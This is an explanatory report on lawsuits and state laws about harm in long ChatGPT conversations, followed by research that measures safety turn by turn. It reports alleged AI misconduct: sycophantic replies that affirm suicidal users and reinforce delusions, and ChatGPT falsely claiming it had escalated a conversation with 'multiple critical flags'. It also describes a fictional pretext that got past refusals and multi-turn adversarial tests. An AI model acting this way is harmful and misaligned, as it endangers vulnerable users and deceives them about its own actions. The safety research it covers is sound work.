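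The February text also kept a firm rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", a sentence Edelson PC itself quotes. This contradicts the plaintiffs' summary, in which *News Alert* describes the ban on encouragement as "downgraded" to an instruction to take care. The plaintiffs argue more convincingly in the complaint that the ban was ineffective because OpenAI combined it with an even stronger order to "never change or quit the conversation".

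They then describe Adam's exchanges as the February rules working as written: acknowledge the emotion, reassure, and continue. The published passage contains all three steps, but it also includes instructions to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to offer factual resources or referrals. A reply that treats suicide as understandable and offers help with a farewell letter breaks those instructions, even if its tone matches the rest of the passage. The rules may still have made such replies more likely by rewarding warmth and forbidding the assistant to end the conversation.

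Under the February text, the assistant should also try to prevent "imminent" real-world harm when it identifies a dangerous situation. The plaintiffs contend that this set an impossibly high bar, because Adam's danger built up over months. Taken literally, "imminent" covers only harm that is about to happen, and most of Adam's messages might not have met that standard. A test based on accumulated risk would have been met by late March at the latest.

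The plaintiffs also connect the February revision with the steep rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT over the following weeks. The timing alone can't establish that link. A new document doesn't change a model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow it, and the complaint doesn't show when that happened. Adam's worsening state could also have led him to write more, regardless of the revision.

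### The instruction to assume good intent

According to the complaint, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent. Edelson PC argues that this made the model disregard accumulated evidence and presume innocence again in each interaction. If that were correct, OpenAI's rules would have required the model to judge each message separately, even though it could read the earlier ones.

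The May 2024 Model Spec does list assuming the best intentions of users and developers as a default behaviour. The same list tells the model to ask clarifying questions when necessary. That concerns unclear tasks more than suspicious motives, so it doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs, but it fits poorly with a general ban on asking. The complaint quotes no sentence that contains such a ban or tells the model to ignore what a user said earlier. A default assumption normally gives way to contrary evidence, and a great deal had accumulated by April 2025.

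Adam's conversations only partly fit the charge about the instruction to assume good intent. On 21 March, ChatGPT at first resisted a question about a method and provided crisis resources, but it answered after Adam said he was building a character. Accepting that explanation from someone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts for months is what the plaintiffs' theory predicts. The plaintiffs add that ChatGPT had itself raised the possibility of a fictional purpose shortly before. On the last night, however, ChatGPT stated that it understood what Adam was asking. An instruction to assume good intent can explain why a model fails to recognise danger, but it is a poor explanation for a harmful answer given after the model has recognised it.

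Gradual weakening of the safeguards may also not fully explain these exchanges. On 21 March, the safeguards failed after a single follow-up message. The plaintiffs call the gradual-weakening explanation "a distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule, and say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If so, part of the problem was a high failure rate from the start. Their excerpts can't establish whether that rate also rose, because the plaintiffs chose the excerpts for their content and don't report how ChatGPT responded to comparable messages in December, February and April.

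### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI argued in November 2025 that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. It also denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had referred him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid using the service for suicide or self-harm or getting around its protective measures.

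The two sides disagree less about the crisis referrals than the headline figure suggests. Edelson PC acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes provided crisis resources and answered Adam's most explicit messages with gentle suggestions to seek help. The complaint is that ChatGPT then continued with the subject.

In one of the messages the plaintiffs quote, Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's claim that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT. This makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but it doesn't decide the case, because California law requires a defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause. His history can also count against OpenAI, because the more plainly he disclosed it, the more reason there was to treat his later questions as dangerous.

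The terms-of-use argument has a similar weakness. The plaintiffs allege that Adam paid for a subscription and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. If ChatGPT stored his age and kept serving him, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that his age breached the terms and so excuses the product. The rule against getting around safeguards helps OpenAI more where Adam gave a false purpose. It helps less if, as the plaintiffs claim, ChatGPT suggested that purpose, and it doesn't help with the final exchange, in which he stated his real purpose.

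### Coordination with other suits

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven other suits over ChatGPT asked for one judge to hear their cases and the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted it on 3 February 2026 in *Order Re* (2026), which brought together twelve cases. The order paused all twelve until a coordination judge took over. It also barred new motions about evidence or the adequacy of the pleadings in the meantime. Murphy removed OpenAI's separate motion for a stay from the calendar because his order made it unnecessary.

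By the summer, a judge was planning how to manage the coordinated cases. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could double from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. On 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

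A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If the court agrees, the Raines would lose the two claims that don't depend on carelessness. Their negligence claims could continue, and whether OpenAI had the 377 flags at the time would matter a great deal to those claims. The plaintiffs could find out from the company's logs if they obtain them through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

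As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have set a trial date for the Raines' case or ruled on the merits of their claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

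## Later lawsuits over long chatbot conversations, and the laws that followed

The lawsuits that followed the Raines' mostly describe weeks or months of conversation. Plaintiffs tend to argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking and that users came to depend on it. Few argue that its safeguards weakened during the conversations. Lawyers for seven plaintiffs made the more common argument in a November 2025 petition to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. In the petition, which appears in the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they blamed ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, flattery, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". They wrote that all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025.

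If the plaintiffs are right about dependence, a long conversation could become more dangerous even if the replies never get worse. The formula for accumulated exposure counts every unsafe reply as equally harmful. But an unsafe reply may do far more damage to someone who has stopped confiding in anyone else than it would have in their first week with the chatbot.

Two of the firms behind the petition had already brought a similar case in October 2024 against Character.AI, its founders and Google. They represented Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), she alleged that he had suffered sexual and emotional abuse in an intense relationship with a chatbot. Her complaint said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in earlier conversations. In the last exchange, he wrote only of coming home to the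 character, and it urged him to do so. His message did not mention suicide, so a filter that checked it alone would have had nothing to flag.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot should have connected the last message with the earlier ones.

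### Zane Shamblin: a hotline number after four and a half hours

Zane Shamblin died by suicide on 25 July 2025, aged 23. He had finished a master's degree in business two months earlier, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026). In the complaint, his parents allege that ChatGPT "goaded" him. They say he started using it for homework. After OpenAI moved it to GPT-4o, they allege, it encouraged him to withdraw from other people, and he became dependent on it and severely depressed. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that they support this with quotations from months of chats.

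CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of Shamblin's messages with ChatGPT, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025). In his final hours, Shamblin wrote repeatedly that he was preparing to die. According to KTVZ, a television station that carried CNN's story, ChatGPT mostly answered with affirmations and at one point wrote, "I'm not here to stop you." It first sent a hotline number after about four and a half hours.

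In OpenAI's example of degradation, the chatbot first gives a correct referral and much later a harmful answer. In Shamblin's last conversation, the harmful answers came first and the referral came late. He also stated his meaning plainly, whereas Setzer's last message was ambiguous, so even a filter that read each message alone could have shown Shamblin a helpline in the first hour. The late referral is therefore better evidence that the failure rate was high throughout the night than that it was rising. To show that safeguards had weakened over the preceding months, his parents would need earlier chats in which he made similar statements and the chatbot gave better replies.

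When the family sued, OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards support.

The Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing them. In a civil suit like this one, plaintiffs can use the breach of a criminal statute to help prove negligence. The Shamblins and three other families in the petition also rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Because that law requires deliberate conduct, it matters what OpenAI's systems had detected and whether anyone at the company knew.

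Tech Justice Law also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to track past conversations and follow up in ways that prolonged engagement. If so, the product could carry personal details from one chat to the next. That would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that connecting the chats was impractical, though it doesn't establish that the product could also carry forward a judgement about risk.

### Allan Brooks: three weeks of agreement

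Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner in his late forties with no history of mental illness, joined the litigation as a survivor. His exchange with ChatGPT in May 2025 ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day for three weeks, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. He believed that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

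The conversations began with thought experiments. Brooks had doubts and kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, as Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount in a psychiatric discussion of the case. Any one of those reassurances could pass for encouragement of an amateur mathematician. The number of times he asked was a warning sign, but a system could have used it only by keeping count of his questions.

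A million words is more than ten times what fits in the context window OpenAI lists for GPT-4o, so by the third week the model can't have been reading the whole exchange. Unless its memory included a note of how the idea began, much of what it read would have been recent text in which it had already treated the discovery as real.

When Brooks finally realised that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. This was untrue, and ChatGPT had no way to trigger a human review or know whether OpenAI's software had flagged anything. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts, so the company no longer needed a classifier to detect the problem. The staff sent largely generic replies, with advice on personalisation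 settings, and didn't escalate the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

These details come from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript with Brooks's permission and published his analysis in October 2025. He also ran ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly earlier that year. The classifiers detect behaviour that can feed a delusion, rather than forbidden subjects. Adler reported that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness". Landymore also reports these results in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

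If Adler chose the 200 messages at random, the rate of agreement he found should be within about five percentage points of the true rate. But an overall rate of 85% doesn't show whether agreement increased over the three weeks. GPT-4o was generally sycophantic at the time, so ChatGPT may have agreed with Brooks just as often on the first day, when there were fewer mistakes to agree with.

Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools able to detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. The classifiers could detect it only if they also marked relatively few replies in harmless chats. If they marked half of all replies in ordinary chats as unwavering agreement, and the marks were independent, only about 0.13% of those chats would have 17 or more marked replies out of 20. A cutoff of 17, the number to expect from Brooks's conversation, would therefore separate chats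 like his from ordinary ones quite well, but it would still flag about 1,300 harmless chats per million. Adler recommends nudging users to start a fresh chat, which would do little harm in those cases.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. In his lawsuit, Brooks alleges defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. Those claims depend less on the state of the safeguards in the third week than on how agreeable the product was throughout.

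### A flagged account that OpenAI restored

In a 2026 California suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and that OpenAI had detected the danger. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, but a human safety team reviewed and restored it the next day. She alleges that the account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming the people he was targeting.

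Doe also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She says the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police eventually arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats.

If this version of events is accurate, a classifier that read too little isn't to blame. The human reviewers may have checked only whether the man's activity fitted the category that had triggered the flag, and ended the review when they found it didn't. If they had instead asked what was happening to him and to the people he named, they would have had reason to keep the account closed whether or not he had any interest in weapons of mass destruction.

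In a different case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about a user's plans if its own staff had read the account.

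Nolan describes another case in which the safeguards responded late. In April 2025 Alex Taylor told ChatGPT he planned to "spill blood". He had schizoaffective disorder and believed OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside the chatbot. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger. Its safety filters then activated, and it urged him to seek help. Police shot Taylor dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. OpenAI said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour.

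Plaintiffs in other 2026 suits also describe delusions that led to danger. In one, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. In another, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Paul Hebert, who sued in May over several months of alleged psychological harm, says OpenAI never answered four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

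The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, sued in October 2026. They say ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026), his father describes "a few conversations" over three months. Brooks's million words and Habib's few conversations are both "long", but a limit on session length would have affected only Brooks. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued alongside Habib's family, also allege manipulation over several months, which they say ended in psychosis.

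### Private suits and state suits

Most of the private suits against OpenAI belong, or are likely to belong, to the same coordinated proceeding (No. 5431) as the Raines' case. They come from several California counties, and the court found that they share questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In making that finding, the court did not decide whether the allegations are true.

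The states have sued OpenAI on different grounds. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its *Complaint* opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in these suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The suits also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which is unrelated to long conversations.

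The state suits address conversation length mainly through allegations about engagement. The eight states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Arizona goes further and challenges the design itself, alleging that ChatGPT simulates compassion to encourage prolonged use and sometimes discourages minors from confiding in family or friends, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

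A state that alleges deception has an easier task than a family that alleges wrongful death, because it has to show that OpenAI's claims misled people, but not why a particular reply failed hundreds of turns into a conversation. OpenAI's August 2025 post supports the charge that its earlier assurances were too broad, but OpenAI can also cite the post as disclosure to anyone who used ChatGPT afterwards. That defense would be weaker if users, and parents in particular, never saw the post.

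Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026, seeking at least $2.035 billion and an order for stronger safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is for children, and cites tests by Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families. The testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. *Oregon Says ChatGPT's Teen Safety Tools Don't Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that they sent 201 prompts that called for a crisis or medical resource, and that ChatGPT provided one for 74% of them. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline for 23%, but encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult for 94%.

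Contrary to the usual worry about long conversations, accounts with weeks of sensitive discussion produced parental alerts, while more than a dozen new accounts initially produced none. A system that needs evidence to accumulate before it sends an alert could produce this pattern. It would suit a child whose danger builds slowly but fail one who is already in crisis when they start using the chatbot. The testers' accounts aren't a sample of real teenagers' accounts, so the results can't show how often such failures happen. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company would keep consulting experts and strengthening its protections, and cited parental settings, break reminders and safeguards tailored to age.

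### What New York and California require

New York was the first of the two states to regulate companion chatbots, with a law passed in May 2025 that took effect on 5 November. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that users express, and refer those users to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

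California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

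Both laws measure a long session in hours of continuing use. Neither limits the number of messages or requires any response to months of daily conversation. Under the three-hour rule, a teenager who chats for two hours every night could go a year without a break reminder. The laws also don't require operators to test whether their safeguards still work after 100 turns.

From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That total won't show what the chatbot wrote after a referral, and neither does OpenAI's count of how often ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help.

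OpenAI might dispute whether these laws cover ChatGPT. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's depends on whether a chatbot is designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The Shamblins' lawyers blame very similar features, so a company that denies that its chatbot has them in a product liability case may also be arguing that these laws don't apply to it.

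### Would an explicit statement have triggered help?

All the deaths and injuries described in detail here, apart from Habib's and those in some of the newest claims, came before the two laws took effect. The cases can still be used to test the laws' main safeguard, a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

The rule would have made the most difference on Shamblin's last night. He stated his intentions repeatedly, so a working protocol should have given him a crisis number hours earlier. Adam Raine's statements were just as clear, but ChatGPT had already given him referrals, so requiring another would have changed little. California's broader duty to prevent self-harm content fits his case better because it covers what the chatbot writes in the rest of the conversation. Its protection depends on how well the operator's protocol works late in a conversation, which the law leaves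 to the operator.

Setzer's earlier disclosures would have met the condition, but his last message would not have, unless the protocol took those disclosures into account. The New York and California laws allow operators to build a protocol that does this but do not clearly require it. Habib's family says the harm came from philosophical conversations about suffering. A referral might have come only after that harm, if he ever stated an intention to ChatGPT.

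Brooks's delusion was about mathematics, so a rule about suicidal statements would not have applied as the delusion grew. New York's notices that he was talking to a machine would have reached him up to 100 times in 300 hours, but he already knew that. A break might have helped more, but California's break reminder covers only users known to be minors, and Brooks was an adult.

The crisis-referral rules wouldn't have applied to Doe's stalker either, because the danger was to the people he named rather than to himself. Covering her case would have required a rule about what a company must do after its reviewers read a user's threat against someone else.

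## Experiments that measure safety turn by turn

Researchers can measure whether a chatbot fails more often late in a conversation than early on by running many conversations and grading every reply. The excerpts in a lawsuit can't show this. Most experiments use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person, because no volunteer could hold the same conversation thousands of times. The results published since November 2025 are mixed.

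### Failure rates at each point in a conversation

Salmani and Lewis provide the clearest evidence of a rising failure rate, from conversations of more than 100 messages. They tested three models that anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the model then kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

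Salmani and Lewis call a message's position in the conversation its depth. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages are at even depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

They explored every branch of a conversation tree up to depth 11. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and so on, until the tree contained 2,048 complete conversations. They built ten trees for each model and request. Because a tree doubles in size with every message, they used unbranched conversations to reach depth 101, running 2,500 for each model and request.

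The share of safe replies fell in every case, from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | Fifty-first reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
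| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline happened early. Averaged across the six rows, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. Under this kind of pressure, a model could become much less reliable within a dozen messages.

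Salmani and Lewis kept grading after the first unsafe reply, so their figures show the failure rate at each position in the conversation. That rate rose, but it could have risen simply because models stayed unsafe after their first failure. If GPT-OSS-20B had a constant 10% chance of a first failure at each reply to the medical request, and stayed unsafe afterwards, about 53% of its conversations would still be safe at the sixth reply, not far from the 46% observed.

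A constant failure rate doesn't explain the four rows that start at 100%. In the branching experiment, those rows are based on only 80 first replies, all of them safe, so the true initial failure rate could have been as high as about 4%. But a constant 4% rate would leave 78% of conversations safe at the sixth reply, and the actual shares ranged from 43% to 61%. The models must have become more likely to reply unsafely as the simulated user persisted.

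The models' replies became less safe even as the simulated user's messages became milder, most clearly after about depth 30 to 40. For much of the remaining conversation, Llama Guard rated roughly half or more of the user's messages as safe, but the share of safe replies was lower and still falling. If the models had responded only to the latest message, their replies should have become safer as the messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies that remained in the transcript made further unsafe replies more likely.

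They don't claim to have shown this, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all grew together. The simulated user was a copy of the same model, so it may have grown milder because it, too, was drifting from its instructions.

The results depend on a single automatic classifier, which nobody checked against human judgement. A classifier that takes earlier turns into account may also mark a harmless late reply as unsafe because of them. The models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and two requests can't show how common the decline is. The simulated user was an adversary seeking forbidden information, not someone in distress.

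In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 vulnerable users by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. The researchers told Claude not to ask for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.

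They looked for replies that would be harmless for most people but could worsen a particular condition. For example, someone with obsessive fears about contamination asks for reassurance, feels better for a while, and asks again. Repeated reassurance, though kind, keeps the compulsion going.

Weilnhammer and colleagues count a message and its reply as one turn. Conversations ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged them complete. A language model then rated each turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour by the chatbot. It read each turn without the rest of the conversation, so concerning behaviour in earlier turns couldn't raise the ratings of later ones.

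Concerning behaviour rose with turn number (F(1, 7289) = 517.73). An F value this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how big the rise was. By a standard conversion, turn number explains about 7% of the variation that other factors in the analysis don't, which is a moderate effect. An earlier version of the paper used a different statistical model with the same number of conversations and reported F(1, 8060) = 18.77, which converts to only about 0.2%. The estimated size therefore depends heavily on the method of analysis.

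The 7,289 in the newer result is also larger than the roughly 6,300 turns that took place. When a conversation ended early, the researchers repeated its last score up to turn 10 so they could compare its course with others, and the significance test seems to have included these copies. If conversations tended to end after an alarming reply, the copies would exaggerate the rise. The researchers checked their method by continuing the shorter conversations to ten turns. This raised the average score for a whole conversation by only 0.23 points, or 5.4%, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same type of course.

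The conversations fell into four types. In low-risk conversations, the scores barely changed. In gradual escalation, they climbed over many turns. In early escalation, they jumped after the first turn and stayed high. In recovery, they rose and then fell. Scores rose most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The four groups overlap a good deal, with a value of only 0.32 on a measure of separation where 1 is perfect. Even so, a rising average can include many conversations that stay safe and some that improve.

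In these results, too, the failure rate rose as conversations went on, but this doesn't establish that the chatbots themselves became less reliable. The simulated users were testing the chatbots' weaknesses, and their later messages may have been harder to answer well.

Another experiment gives better evidence that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. In 518 conversations, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and then continued the conversation. The chatbot's later replies scored lower for concerning behaviour than those in matched conversations that kept the original reply. But the simulated user also wrote new messages after the change, so part of the benefit may have come from a calmer user.

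### Time to the first failure

Some tests end as soon as a chatbot fails, so they measure how long it takes to fail but not whether it would have recovered or got worse. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. They created 50 simulated patients and tested each model with all of them, for a total of 150 tests of up to 20 rounds (a round is one message and its reply).

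The researchers applied two kinds of pressure. In the scripted version, the patient followed a plan that grew more demanding whatever the model replied. In the adaptive version, the patient chose each message in response to the model's last reply. A test ended when the model crossed a boundary set out in the patient's profile, for example by approving of self-harm or a harmful belief, or by promising that the patient would definitely be fine.

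Models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of scripted tests and 88% of adaptive ones. When they did, the first failure came at round 9.21 on average with the script and round 4.64 with the adaptive patient. About half the failures were false certainty, such as guaranteeing that nothing would go wrong. In another 20.5%, the model took on a professional's role, and in 12.1% it encouraged the patient to depend on it. Approval of self-harm was less common.

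A model with a constant 9.8% chance of failing in each round, independent of earlier rounds, would fail at least once in 87% of 20-round tests. A failure rate of 87% over 20 rounds therefore doesn't mean that the models deteriorated. A single-turn test of such a model would find a failure only about one time in ten.

If the chance of failure were a constant 9.8% per round, the average first failure would come at about round 7.3. In the scripted tests the average was later, at round 9.21, so the chance of failure must have increased during the conversation. But the script was designed to become more demanding, so the increase may reflect that rather than any weakening in the models.

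In the adaptive tests, the first failure came earlier on average than the 7.2 rounds expected if the chance of failure were the same in every round. The chance of a first failure must have been highest near the start, perhaps because the combinations of patient and model most likely to fail did so early. To reduce these failures, a developer would need to improve the first few replies, and reminders after 50 messages would come too late.

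The 20-round limit and the stopping rule also leave open how often a chatbot would fail over a whole conversation. Someone who receives 15 false reassurances is in a different position from someone who receives one followed by sound advice, but Cheng and colleagues record one failure in both cases.

### When later replies get better

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues found that chatbot replies mostly improved as a crisis developed. They started from 18 reported cases of harm, including Adam Raine's, with three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They then varied the circumstances and the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios.

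GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. The researchers sent the messages to four models, producing 8,640 conversations with an average of about 18 exchanges each. A smaller version of GPT-5 then judged whether each reply, taken alone, improved the user's situation, worsened it or had little effect. Excluding the opening messages, which came before the crisis, it judged that 53% of replies helped and 37% did harm.

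GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76.4% in the first stage of a crisis to 93.0% in the fourth. The share rose from 44.3% to 67.8% for Gemma 3 and from 35.9% to 48.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, while Euryale, a model popular for role-play, stayed at about 26%. Across all four models, the odds that a reply would help instead of harm rose 14.2% with each stage. This effect is small, since one stage would raise a 52% share of helpful replies to about 55%.

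Only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, where the share of helpful replies dropped sharply for every model except GPT-5. Part of the drop may come from the topic itself, because homicide was among the topics the models handled worst at any stage.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that models respond better once a crisis becomes explicit. The models they tested often missed indirect signs. In one scenario, a suicidal user described setting bills to pay automatically, writing down passwords and preparing a folder of documents for a niece. Gemma 3 praised this as practical and brave. Like the advertisement for the dog's new home, the message signaled danger only in light of what the user had already disclosed.

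The judging method may account for some of the apparent improvement. To keep its ratings independent, the judge did not read the earlier conversation, but it did receive a description of the scenario, including the harm expected at the end. It could therefore mark down an early reply for missing a danger that was not yet apparent from the conversation. Later, once the user had made the danger clear, the judge and the model had closer to the same information.

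Even if the improvement is genuine, safeguards may still erode. In these scenarios, the user's distress becomes easier to recognise as the conversation gets longer, which could hide a decline in reliability. Salmani and Lewis's simulated users had the opposite effect, since their harmful aim became less obvious in the wording of their messages. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers would need to send the same message early in some conversations and late in others, with different amounts of harmless or troubling text before it.

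Explicit statements don't guarantee a good response either, as Zane Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT showed. However, the four models in the simulation did not include GPT-4o, the model he allegedly used.

### What simulated users exaggerate and leave out

Simulated users are most useful for controlled comparisons. Researchers can test every model with the same simulated patient, repeat a conversation to see how much chance affects it, or change one reply and observe what follows. They can do this without exposing anyone in distress to a harmful answer.

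But simulated users are much more single-minded than most people. Salmani and Lewis's simulated users pursued one harmful request for 50 messages, and Cheng and colleagues designed their simulated patients to push models across a boundary. A real person may change the subject, accept a refusal, talk to a friend or close the app. Failure rates from these tests therefore measure how models respond to persistent pressure, not how often an ordinary user will receive a harmful reply. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) goes further by revising simulated clients until harm appears, so its success rates of over 90% describe worst cases.

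The messages for the 2,160 scenarios have a different fault. GPT-5 wrote them all in advance, so nothing the model said could calm the users or make them worse. This keeps the test equal for all models but removes the way a user and a chatbot influence each other.

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to assess a sample of 375 exchanges. The doctors gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and 80% of the ratings were "broadly plausible" or better. Because the doctors read one exchange at a time, their ratings are evidence that the individual messages are realistic, but the conversations as a whole could still be unlike those most people would have.

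The doctors also rated the chatbots' replies, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the automatic judge's, at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, they agreed slightly less, at 0.41. The automatic judge was therefore about as close to a doctor's opinion as a second doctor was, but clinicians often disagree about what is concerning. This disagreement matters most when comparing individual replies, because averages over thousands of exchanges are less sensitive to it.

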